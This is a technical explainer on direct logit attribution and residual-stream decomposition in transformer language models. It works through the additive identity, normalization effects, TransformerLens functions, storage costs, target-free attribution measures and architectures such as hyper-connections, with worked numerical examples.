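# Direct logit attribution and residual-stream decomposition: what they measure in a transformer and where they mislead

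## How a transformer's output is built as a sum

Direct logit attribution and residual-stream decomposition trace a language model's prediction back to the parts of the model that produced it. They are techniques from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, and they apply to transformers, the architecture behind GPT, Llama and most other large language models. A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It keeps one vector of numbers for each token position, and each layer adds to that vector. The final vector at each position is therefore a sum, and anyone with access to the model's internals can separate the terms and calculate how much each part of the model added to a given token's score.

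The approach dates from 2020 and 2021. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, which applied the output step of the 48-layer version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to vectors from its middle layers. The results were mostly sensible guesses at the next word, and they got closer to the final prediction over successive layers. This suggested that the middle-layer vectors in GPT-2 already use the same coordinates as the final vector. nostalgebraist attributed this partly to the architecture, since every layer computes $x + f(x)$ and can easily learn to leave most of $x$ unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails on some other models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

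A year later, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic worked out the algebra in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They treated the running vector as a communication channel between all layers and expanded the model's output into a sum of separate paths. They did this only for toy attention-only transformers with at most two layers, and called the lack of MLP layers "a major weakness of our work". They also ignored biases and layer normalization. Full models have all of these parts, which cause most of the method's problems.

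### One position, from token to probability

This section uses GPT-2 small as its example. According to *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026), the model has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of width 768, and 24 additions to the running vector, two per layer. It is a decoder-only model, so the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones.

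For the last token of a prompt, at position $i$, the model looks up a vector $e$ in its embedding matrix. GPT-2 adds a second vector $p$ that depends only on the position. (Many newer models encode position inside the attention computation instead, so they have no $p$.) The sum $x^0 = e + p$ is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

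Each layer begins with its attention heads, the only parts that carry information from one position to another. A head works on normalized copies of the streams. It computes a query vector $q_i$ from the current position, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ from each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weight on position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

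where $d_k$ is the length of a key, 64 in GPT-2 small. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the result by its own output matrix:

$$a^{l,h} = W_O^{l,h} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

Most code stacks the averaged value vectors of all 12 heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that multiplying each head's vector by its own block and adding the results gives the same output. The attention layer's output is therefore the sum of 12 head outputs, plus a constant bias vector in models that have one.

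Once the model has added these to the stream, the MLP layer takes over. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small two-layer network that works on one position at a time. It multiplies a normalized copy of the stream by an input matrix, applies an activation function $g$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by an output matrix. Leaving out biases, and writing $N$ for the normalization and $x^{\mathrm{mid}}$ for the stream after the attention heads have added their outputs:

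$$m^l = W_{\mathrm{out}}^l \, g\left(W_{\mathrm{in}}^l \, N(x^{\mathrm{mid},l})\right)$$

The outputs of $g$ are the activations of the layer's neurons, of which GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer. Each activation multiplies one fixed column of the output matrix, so $m^l$ is also a sum, with one term per neuron.

After the twelfth layer the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector $u_t$ for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its logit, and a last softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

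$$z_t = u_t \cdot N(x^L), \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

### The additive identity

Nothing in this sequence overwrites the stream. Every layer adds to it, so for a model with $L$ layers the final state at a position is

$$x^L = e + p + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l$$

again leaving the attention layers' bias vectors aside. A component is any part that contributes a vector to this sum: the embedding, a head, an MLP layer or, on a finer split, a single neuron. The vector it adds on a given input is its component output. GPT-2 small has 158 terms at the level of heads and MLP layers (two embeddings, 144 heads, 12 MLP layers). Adding them up, with the biases, reproduces the model's last hidden state to within rounding error. The identity involves no fitting and no approximation.

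The output is a sum because of the network's design. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived an earlier form of this sum for image-recognition networks. It requires that the old vector pass each layer unchanged and that no operation act on the stream after the addition. If layer $l$ multiplies the old vector by a factor $\lambda_l$ before adding to it, the result is a weighted sum in which each term is multiplied by the factors of all later layers. They also found that such networks train badly. Their 110-layer network had a 6.61% error on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark. When they halved both the old vector and the layer's output at every step, the error rose to 12.35%, and when they halved only the old vector, training did not converge well.

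The original transformer breaks the second condition because it normalizes the stream itself after every addition. Under this design, called Post-LN, each later layer recentres and rescales whatever the early layers wrote. In a Pre-LN model, each layer normalizes only the copy it takes as input, and the stream itself isn't normalized until the end. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) argued for Pre-LN because it makes training easier. Post-LN models start out with large gradients near the output and need a slow warm-up of the learning rate, which Pre-LN models can do without. The clean sum that interpretability researchers rely on is a by-product of this fix for unstable training. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) lists GPT-2, GPT-3, Llama and Llama 2 as Pre-LN models and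 the first GPT as Post-LN.

An exact sum can still have terms that depend on one another, and here they do. Each head and each MLP layer computes its output from the stream as it stands at that point, which is to say from the total of all earlier terms, and the computation is nonlinear. A toy model makes this concrete. Let the stream be a single number, with no normalization:

- The embedding puts in 2.
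- Component A adds 3, which brings the stream to 5.
- Component B adds $-\max(0, x - 4)$, where $x$ is the stream at that point. With $x = 5$ this is −1.

The final value is the sum of the terms, 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, but B added −1 only because A had added 3. Without A's 3, the stream would have stayed at 2 and B would have added 0.

The embedding is the only term that doesn't depend on the others. Elhage and colleagues studied the token embedding alone, in a transformer with no layers. Such a model can at best approximate bigram statistics, which are how often one token directly follows another. Every deeper model also includes this term, and it often seems to help with pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

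### Normalization

One step separates the sum from the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as the sum above multiplied by the unembedding matrix, an equation that leaves out the final normalization. GPT-2 and Llama both have one, in different forms. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} (x_k - \mu)^2$$

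Here $d$ is the width of the vector, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, a cheaper variant that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed. It drops the mean and, in most implementations, the bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}$$

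When the mean of $x$ is zero and there is no bias, the two formulas agree. (Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.)

Most of LayerNorm preserves the decomposition into a sum. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix that removes the part of a vector along the all-ones direction, so centring the sum gives the same result as centring each term and then adding. The gain is a diagonal matrix, so it also distributes over the terms. The bias is a constant that the model adds once, and it belongs to no component. Ferrando and colleagues show how to fold all three into the weight matrix that follows. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) works out when the linear layers before a LayerNorm can absorb the centring instead, which turns the LayerNorm into an RMSNorm without changing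 the model's predictions.

The division is not linear, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. Take RMSNorm with a gain of one on a stream of width two, and suppose that two components wrote (1, 1) and (6, 0). The stream is (7, 1), its RMS is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, and the normalized stream is (1.4, 0.2). Normalizing the two vectors separately gives (1, 1) and (1.41, 0), which add up to (2.41, 1) instead. Dividing both by 5 gives (0.2, 0.2) and (1.2, 0), which add up to the correct (1.4, 0.2). The decomposition therefore stays exact after normalization, as long as every term is divided by the RMS from the actual run. Removing either vector would change that divisor.

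Division also discards the length of the stream. Zhang and Sennrich show that multiplying the input of RMSNorm by a constant does not change the output, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves geometrically that the output always lies on an ellipsoid determined by the gain alone. Doubling the length of every component's output in the final stream would therefore leave the logits unchanged. A component output of length 10 may be large in one model and negligible in another, depending on the rest of the stream.

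### Where the nonlinearity enters

The rest of the forward pass consists of matrix multiplications and additions. Nonlinearity enters in four places:

1. The attention softmax, which turns query–key scores into weights. Attention would be nonlinear even without the exponential, since each score is a product of two vectors that both come from the stream, and the resulting weights then multiply the values. It is usual to count all of this as one.
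2. The activation function in the MLP layers.
3. The normalizations. GPT-2 small has 25, one before each of the 24 additions and one before the unembedding.
4. The output softmax.

The attention softmax, the MLP activation and the 24 normalizations inside the layers all act while the model is computing the terms. After a run, the terms are fixed vectors that can simply be added. These operations matter again when explaining how a term was produced or predicting how it would change. Attention is easier to handle. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one records the attention weights in a first run and holds them fixed in a second, the logits of their attention-only models become a linear function of the input tokens. This does not work for a model with MLP layers, because their activation function is still nonlinear when the attention weights are fixed.

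The final normalization and the output softmax act on the finished sum, so they affect even the simplest decomposition. Splitting the logits into contributions does not split the probabilities, because the same rise in a token's logit can change its probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on the other tokens' logits.

### What a component wrote, what it added, and what would happen without it

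These questions are easy to confuse, but the toy model shows that they have different answers. If its unembedding multiplies the final stream by 2, the final value of 4 gives some token a logit of 8.

Component A's output is 3. In a real model, a component's output is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it does not yet correspond to any token.

That directly adds 3 × 2 = 6 of the output's 8. Direct logit attribution (DLA) computes this quantity in a real model by dividing the component's output by the divisor recorded at the final normalization, then taking the dot product with the token's unembedding vector.

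Without A, the stream would stay at 2, B would add nothing, and the logit would be 4. The logit would fall by 4 rather than 6 because B had been cancelling a third of what A wrote. Measuring this drop in a real model requires an ablation, which replaces the component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and then recomputes every later layer. The resulting change in the model's output is the component's total effect. The recorded terms 2, 3 and −1 do not determine this effect, because if B wrote −1 on every input, the terms would be the same but removing A would lower the logit by 6.

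## What is computed and stored: splitting the residual stream by component

A single forward pass (one run of the model on a prompt) produces every term of the sum. Interpretability tools record some of these terms and compute further quantities from them, or from the model's weights. The common ones are:

| Quantity | Inputs | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component output | One forward pass | Memory only | The vector that a component added to the stream |
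| Head output by source token | One forward pass | One small matrix product per head and source position | How much of a head's output came from each position |
| Feature activation | One forward pass, plus an auxiliary model trained on a large dataset | One pass through the auxiliary model | How strongly a learned direction is present |
| Norm, projection or proximity share | Component outputs | A few operations per stored number | The size of a part relative to the sum, for no particular token |
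| Direct logit attribution | Component outputs, unembedding | One dot product per component and token | A component's direct addition to a token's logit |
| Logit lens | Stream states, unembedding | One full unembedding per state | What the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers |
| Weight projection | Weights alone | One matrix product | The tokens that an output direction would raise, on any input |
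| Gradient attribution | One forward and one backward pass | About three forward passes, for all components together | A linear estimate of the effect of changing each component |
| Mean component output | A dataset | One forward pass per text | A baseline for ablation |
| Ablation | One forward pass, then one more per component | Grows with the number of components | A component's total effect |

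### From layers to neurons

The coarsest split has one term per layer. It requires only the residual stream before and after each layer, because the difference is what the layer added. In GPT-2 small, this gives 12 terms plus the two embeddings. Splitting each layer into its attention output and its MLP output gives 24 terms plus the embeddings. This finer split can reveal cancellation within a layer. If attention adds 3 along some direction and the MLP subtracts 3, the combined term for the layer is zero along that direction.

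Below that come the single heads, and each head's output splits again into one term per position that it reads from:

$$a_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O^{l,h} v_j$$

Each term in an attention head's output is an attention weight times a value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) treat the attention weights as fixed for a given run, so each term is an independent channel from one position to another. The number of channels grows with the length of the prompt. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so a prompt of that length has 147,456 channels into its last position.

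Attention weights alone are a poor guide to the size of these terms. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1 after multiplication by the output matrix, and 10% on a name whose vector has length 5. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the name contributes one of length 0.5. For this reason, *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a viewer that shows a contribution map next to each head's attention map.

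By the middle layers, the stream at a source position $s$ also contains information about other words, because earlier heads have moved it there from other positions. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives two ways of assigning a prediction to input words. The simpler one adds up everything that heads in all layers read from position $s$ and credits it to the word at $s$, which assumes that each stream keeps its token's identity throughout. The other splits each term in that sum among the input words, in proportion to how much of each word the stream at $s$ is estimated to hold. The two would agree if no information moved between positions. The second result is easier to interpret, but it is an estimate because the proportions come from a proximity measure rather than an exact decomposition.

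The split of an MLP output into neurons, now with the bias included, is

$$m^l = b_{\mathrm{out}}^l + \sum_n g_n w_n$$

Here $g_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n$ is its column of the output matrix. Llama and Gemma have gated MLPs, where the activation is a product of two numbers, but each neuron still contributes one number times one fixed vector. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its MLPs, the router's weight for the chosen MLP also multiplies the term. A strongly active neuron with a short $w_n$ adds little to the residual stream, so Tufanov and colleagues' tool lists the neurons that contributed most to a step rather than the most active ones, as earlier tools did.

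### Biases and reconstruction errors

A list of all heads, neurons and embeddings in GPT-2 small falls short of the stream by 24 vectors, because each attention layer and each MLP also adds a constant output bias. Every head has a value bias $b_V$ too. The attention weights of a head add up to one, so the head adds $W_O b_V$ to the stream whatever it attends to, and it makes no difference to the model which head carries this constant. TransformerLens, an open-source Python library that Neel Nanda created for recording and editing a model's activations, can move the value biases of all heads into the layer's output bias. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* gives the formula, in the notation used here:

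$$b_O^{\mathrm{new}} = b_O + \sum_h W_O^h b_V^h$$

The layer's total output stays the same, but every head's recorded output changes by a constant vector, so head outputs from a processed copy of GPT-2 cannot be compared with those from an unprocessed copy.

Features bring in a different remainder. A feature is a direction learned by an auxiliary sparse model, which researchers use as a unit of analysis in place of neurons. One type of auxiliary model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active directions out of many thousands. Another is the transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a model card on the Hugging Face model-sharing site, lists SAEs at three sites and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Applied to an MLP output, either type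 gives

$$m^l = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_k f_k d_k + \varepsilon$$

where $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, $d_k$ is its direction, $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, meaning everything the auxiliary model failed to rebuild. The equation is exact only because $\varepsilon$ is whatever makes it exact.

A small error can make up a large share of an MLP's contribution to one token's score. Suppose an MLP writes (3, 4) and its features add up to (2, 3.5). The error is (1, 0.5). Its squared length is 1.25, compared with 25 for the whole output, so the features account for 95% of the output by that measure. But for a token whose unembedding vector is (1, 0), the MLP contributes 3 to the score and 1 of that comes from the error, so an analysis that listed only the features would miss a third of the MLP's contribution.

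SAEs trained on the residual stream need separate treatment because they split the running total at one layer, which includes everything that earlier layers wrote. Adding up the features of SAEs from different layers therefore counts the earlier layers' output more than once.

### How TransformerLens does it

Larson (2026) announced the library's current major version, 3, in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026. It launched with support for 48 architectures. Earlier versions reimplemented every model in one common form, called HookedTransformer, while version 3 wraps the original Hugging Face code. Larson plans to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version.

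This changed a default that matters for decomposition. The old loader preprocessed the weights and the new one leaves them as they are, unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. That call applies four steps:

- It folds each normalization's gain and bias into the matrix that follows. With row vectors, as in *further comments*, a file of notes on the library's code, the new matrix is $W_{\mathrm{eff}} = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma) W$ and the new bias is $B_{\mathrm{eff}} = B + \beta W$.
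- It centres every matrix that writes to the stream, by subtracting the mean. LayerNorm would discard that part anyway.
- It centres the unembedding by subtracting the average unembedding vector from each token's vector. All logits then shift by the same amount, which the softmax ignores, and a component no longer gets a score for raising every token equally.
- It folds the value biases as above.

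TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that direct logit attribution on raw weights gives "different (wrong) attributions". This happens because the attribution function in the library's code divides each term by the recorded scale and multiplies it by the unembedding without applying the final normalization's gain. The scores therefore omit the gain unless the user has folded it into the unembedding.

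The TransformerLens functions `decompose_resid` and `accumulated_resid` have similar output formats but return different quantities. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), an annotated copy of the source code, `decompose_resid` returns the embeddings and the output of each attention layer and MLP, which add up to the residual stream. `accumulated_resid` returns running totals, the stream at the start of each layer and at the end of the model, so adding them together would be meaningless. The functions also normalize differently. `decompose_resid` can divide all its terms by the same normalization factor, recorded in the actual run. When `accumulated_resid` covers the whole model, it computes a new mean and variance for every state, because the logit lens treats each state as if it were the final one.

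The documentation demonstrates `accumulated_resid` and `decompose_resid` on an eight-layer toy model with the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". `accumulated_resid` returns nine states. With ranks counted from zero, the token " road" has rank 4,442 in the initial state, 78 before the seventh layer, 387 before the eighth and 6 at the end. For `decompose_resid`, the example keeps only the ten rows for embeddings and attention outputs, and scores each row for " road" at all seven token positions. It then prints "3_attn_out", the output of the fourth attention layer, as the most important component.

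That answer comes from an indexing mistake. The code finds the largest score with `torch.argmax`, which by default returns an index into the flattened array. The label "3_attn_out" is at index 5, so the function must have returned 5. In the flattened array, index 5 is the sixth position of the first row, so the largest score belongs to the token embedding at " cross". According to the same documentation, keeping track of indexes is the biggest source of bugs in the code.

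`stack_head_results` returns one row per head, with labels such as L0H0. These rows don't add up to the residual stream, but an optional last row contains whatever they leave out. `get_full_resid_decomposition` returns a complete set of rows. In GPT-2 small there are 37,011, one for each of the 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, two for the embeddings and one for all the biases. With whole MLP outputs instead of neurons there are 159 rows, and the bias row then omits the MLP biases because the MLP outputs already include them.

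### Storage

Storing every neuron's output vector takes too much memory. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, each of which writes a vector of 768 four-byte numbers, for a total of about 113 MB per token. A 1,024-token prompt would take 116 GB. But each vector is the neuron's activation times $w_n$, which is the same for every token and already part of the model's weights, so a tool only has to store the activations, which take 147 KB per token.

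| Level in GPT-2 small | Terms | As full vectors, per token | Enough to rebuild them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP outputs | 24 | 74 KB | 74 KB |
| Heads | 144 | 442 KB | 37 KB of averaged value vectors |
| Heads by source token, at position 1,024 | 147,456 | 453 MB | 0.6 MB of attention weights, plus 38 MB of value vectors that all positions share |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 113 MB | 147 KB of activations |

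TransformerLens never caches neuron vectors, on the grounds that they are expensive to store and cheap to compute. If the user only wants each neuron's score along one direction $p$, such as a token's unembedding vector, the library doesn't build the vectors at all. It multiplies the output matrix by $p$ first and then applies the activations. With LayerNorm and a frozen scale $s$, the score of neuron $n$ is

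$$\frac{g_n}{s}\left(w_n \cdot p - \bar{w}_n \sum_k p_k\right)$$

where $\bar{w}_n$ is the mean of the entries of $w_n$. The second term does the centring, and RMSNorm models don't need it. The result is one number per neuron instead of 768.

Tufanov and colleagues split the work similarly. Their viewer takes the stream states, the attention and MLP outputs, the attention weights, the head outputs and the neuron activations from one forward pass. It computes importances within a layer and projections onto the vocabulary only when a user clicks on an element. They tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

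The error term can take more space to store than the features. If 100 features are active at one site, their indices and activations take 800 bytes at four bytes per number. The error is a dense vector, which takes 3,072 bytes in GPT-2 small. Recomputing it later instead of storing it requires the original activation vector, which is the same size.

### Measures that need no target token

We can also compare component outputs with one another, or with their sum, without choosing a token to explain. The simplest measure is the length (norm) of each vector. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) used norms to compare how much an attention block brings in from other positions with how much it keeps of the position's own vector. In the masked language models it examined, the share from other positions was well below half. An analysis of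 attention weights alone would miss this because it ignores the residual connection.

Length does not measure direction, however, and two long vectors may cancel. Projecting each part onto the sum takes direction into account. For parts $z_j$ with sum $y$, the share of part $j$ is $z_j \cdot y / \lVert y \rVert^2$. These shares can be positive or negative, and they always add up to one.

A third measure is proximity, from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), which calls its method ALTI. It scores a part by how close it lies to the sum, in Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates). Ferrando and Voita use it in this form:

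$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

Dividing by the total over all parts gives shares between zero and one.

Take three parts, (6, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, 2), with sum (4, 3):

| Part | Length | Projection share | Proximity | Proximity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 6.08 | 1.08 | 3 | 60% |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | −0.32 | 0 | 0% |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 40% |

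The vectors (−2, 0) and (0, 2) have equal length, although the first works against the sum and the second adds to it. Projection distinguishes them by sign. Proximity gives (−2, 0) a share of zero, even though it removed a third of what (6, 1) wrote in the first coordinate. All three measures rank (6, 1) highest, but (0, 2) contributes twice as much as (6, 1) to the logit of a token whose unembedding vector is (0, 1). No measure can detect this without a target token.

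Proximity shares also depend on how finely one splits the stream. As long as a part does not overshoot the sum in any coordinate, its proximity before the cut-off at zero is $\sum_k \mathrm{sign}(y_k)\, z_{j,k}$. This is a projection onto the signs of the sum, and splitting a part into pieces leaves the total unchanged. Where a part overshoots, the excess lowers its proximity. The part (6, 1) overshoots the 4 in the first coordinate, so it gets 3 instead of 7. If it came from two heads that each wrote (3, 0.5), each would get 3.5, and their joint share would be 78% instead of 60%. A part equal to twice the sum gets zero. Ferrando and Voita observe that whole MLP layers generally score higher than single heads, which they expect because they don't divide the MLPs any further.

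Their method, information flow routes, applies these shares one step at a time. It starts from the final stream state at a position, computes the share of each vector that the last sublayer added together, and keeps those above a threshold (0.03 or 0.04 in their GPT-2 small examples). It then repeats the procedure for each state that the kept vectors came from, which produces a graph of the paths that built the final state. On a batch of 50 prompts this took 5 seconds, against 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated method based on patching (ablation with values from another prompt). The 8 minutes come from the ACDC paper, so the hardware may have differed. Still, information flow routes is bound to take much less compute, because it needs one forward pass and ACDC needs hundreds.

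Ferrando and Voita checked the routes on a standard test case, in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes consisted largely of heads that earlier patching work had found, but they also included several heads that patching had not found and that appeared in nearly every run. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared on control prompts with three different names. A high share is therefore evidence that a head shaped the stream, but connecting the head to the choice of "Mary" requires a comparison like this one. Consistent with this, the pattern of shares in Llama 2 7B depended more on the current token's part of speech than on the next token's.

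### Architectures that change the sum

Some models normalize each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. OLMo 2 does this for attention and MLP outputs, and Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalize each sublayer's input. The sum over sublayers stays exact in these models if one records each output after its normalization. TransformerLens groups OLMo 2 with BERT-style models as "post-norm", but BERT is a Post-LN model. It normalizes the stream itself after each addition, so its stream is not a plain sum of sublayer outputs.

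The heads are harder to separate in these models because the model sums their outputs before normalizing them. Each head's share of what the layer wrote is its raw output divided by the RMS of the whole attention output and multiplied by the gain, so removing one head changes the divisor for all the others in the layer. In the June 2026 code, `stack_head_results` only multiplies by the output matrix, so on such models its rows are the raw head outputs and don't add up to the layer's term. The optional remainder row would absorb the mismatch without warning.

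Gemma models multiply the token embedding by the square root of the residual stream's width (48 for a width of 2,304), so the embedding's term in the sum is the scaled vector.

Parallel blocks, as in GPT-J and the Pythia models, leave the sum as it is. The attention layer and the MLP read the same state, and the model adds both outputs at once:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(N(x^{l-1})) + \mathrm{MLP}(N(x^{l-1}))$$

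There is no intermediate state between the two, and the heads of a layer cannot influence the MLP of the same layer.

A larger change is to let each layer attend over the outputs of earlier layers. Each layer's input is then a weighted sum of those outputs, with its own set of weights. A component therefore makes a separate contribution to each later layer instead of a single contribution to a shared stream, and the final prediction depends directly on only the last set of weights.

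Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied them in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 43-layer model with 284 billion parameters and four streams per position. If $X_l$ is a matrix with one row per stream, each sublayer $F_l$ updates it as follows:

$$X_{l+1} = H_l^{\mathrm{res}} X_l + (H_l^{\mathrm{post}})^{\top} F_l(H_l^{\mathrm{pre}} X_l)$$

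The read weights $H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ combine the streams into one input, the write weights $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ distribute the output over the streams, and the mixer $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the streams with one another. All three depend on the token. This model's mixers are doubly stochastic (their entries are non-negative, and each row and column sums to one), so a long product of them does not amplify the signal.

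The decomposition survives in a modified form. The mixers combine whole streams and never rotate the vectors inside them, so a component's output reaches the end of each stream pointing in its original direction, multiplied by a number. Those numbers are the entries of

$$c_l = H_{L-1}^{\mathrm{res}} \cdots H_{l+1}^{\mathrm{res}} (H_l^{\mathrm{post}})^{\top}$$

with $L$ here counting sublayers. If the model merges its streams with weights $r$ before the unembedding, the component's term in the final vector is its output times $r \cdot c_l$. A tool that omits this factor gives some components too much credit and others too little. In the special case of equal merging weights, the mixers drop out of the factor because their columns add up to one, although they still affect what later layers read.

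Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixers of layers 22 to 42 with the identity, so that the streams no longer exchanged anything there. This raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) on web text by only 1.9%. Doing the same in layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41%, but fixing each early mixer at its average over many tokens raised it by only 0.2%. An approximate decomposition could therefore probably treat the early mixers as constants and ignore the late ones, though these figures are averages over a corpus and the error for a single prediction may be larger.

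The read and write weights are harder to simplify. A typical sublayer concentrates its weight on about two of the four streams, but keeping only the two largest weights for each token raised perplexity by 12 to 14%. Keeping the largest three raised it by at most 2.7%. The main stream also changes with depth. At 38% of the sublayers, the main stream for reading differs from the main stream for writing. From layer 1 onward, the average cosine similarity between streams is 0.40, so a readout of any single stream would miss much of what the others carry.

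## Direct logit attribution: scoring each component against a token

Unlike norms, projections and proximity shares, direct logit attribution (DLA) uses a target token. It scores each component's output by how much that output directly added to the token's logit in a given run.

### From component output to score

Let $c$ be the vector that a component added to the stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. Let $s$ be the frozen scale, the divisor that the final normalization used in the actual run. With LayerNorm this is the standard deviation of the final stream, and with RMSNorm it is the RMS. To score $c$ against token $t$:

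1. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract the mean of the entries of $c$, written $\bar{c}$, from every entry. RMSNorm models skip this step.
2. Divide by $s$.
3. Multiply entry by entry by the gain $\gamma$ of the final normalization.
4. Take the dot product with the token's unembedding vector $u_t$.

In one line:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_c(t) = u_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{c - \bar{c}}{s}\right)$$

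Once $s$ is a constant, every step is linear in $c$, so the scores add up. The means of all the component outputs sum to the mean $\mu$ of the final stream, which gives

$$\sum_c \mathrm{DLA}_c(t) = u_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{x^L - \mu}{s}\right) = z_t - u_t \cdot \beta - b_t$$

Here $\beta$ is the final LayerNorm's bias and $b_t$ is the token's bias in the unembedding, if the model has one. Neither belongs to a component. The sum on the left must include everything in the residual stream, including the embeddings and the layers' output biases.

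The equality is exact, so it is a good test of the code. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) checked that the scores of the embedding and all attention and MLP layers sum to the final logit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model with RMSNorm. The check used 32-bit numbers, while the main experiments used 16-bit ones.

The centring and the gain can also move to the token's side of the dot product:

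$$\mathrm{DLA}_c(t) = c \cdot d_t, \qquad d_t = \frac{\gamma \odot u_t - \overline{\gamma \odot u_t}}{s}$$

A program can therefore compute one direction $d_t$ per token and take its dot product with each component output.

### A worked example

Suppose a model uses RMSNorm with a gain of 1 and has a residual stream of width two. The embedding writes (3, 0), head A writes (3, 0) and head B writes (0, 8). The final stream is their sum, (6, 8), and its RMS is $\sqrt{(36 + 64)/2} \approx 7.071$.

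Suppose we want to know why the model prefers one token, with unembedding vector (1, 1), to another, with unembedding vector (0, 1). The logit difference is the dot product of the normalized stream and the difference between these vectors, (1, 0).

| Component | Output | Output divided by 7.071 | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 0) | (0.424, 0) | 0.424 |
| Head A | (3, 0) | (0.424, 0) | 0.424 |
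| Head B | (0, 8) | (0, 1.131) | 0 |
| Sum | (6, 8) | (0.849, 1.131) | 0.849 |

The embedding and head A each contribute half of the logit difference. Head B raises both tokens' logits by 1.131, so it doesn't change the difference, and it wouldn't change the softmax probabilities either if these were the only two tokens.

A score of zero means only that B wrote nothing along the chosen direction. B still affects the logit difference through the divisor, since its output accounts for 32 of the 50 under the square root. Removing B would therefore change the scores of the other two components.

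### Choosing the token

In TransformerLens, the function that computes these scores takes a stack of component outputs, a correct token and, optionally, an incorrect one. If given both tokens, it subtracts the incorrect token's unembedding vector from the correct token's. The library's documentation page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* warns that choosing the tokens is "both important and difficult", and recommends also looking at a component's effect on all tokens. GPT-2 small has 158 components (heads, MLP layers and embeddings) and 50,257 tokens, so scoring every component against every token gives about 8 million scores per prediction.

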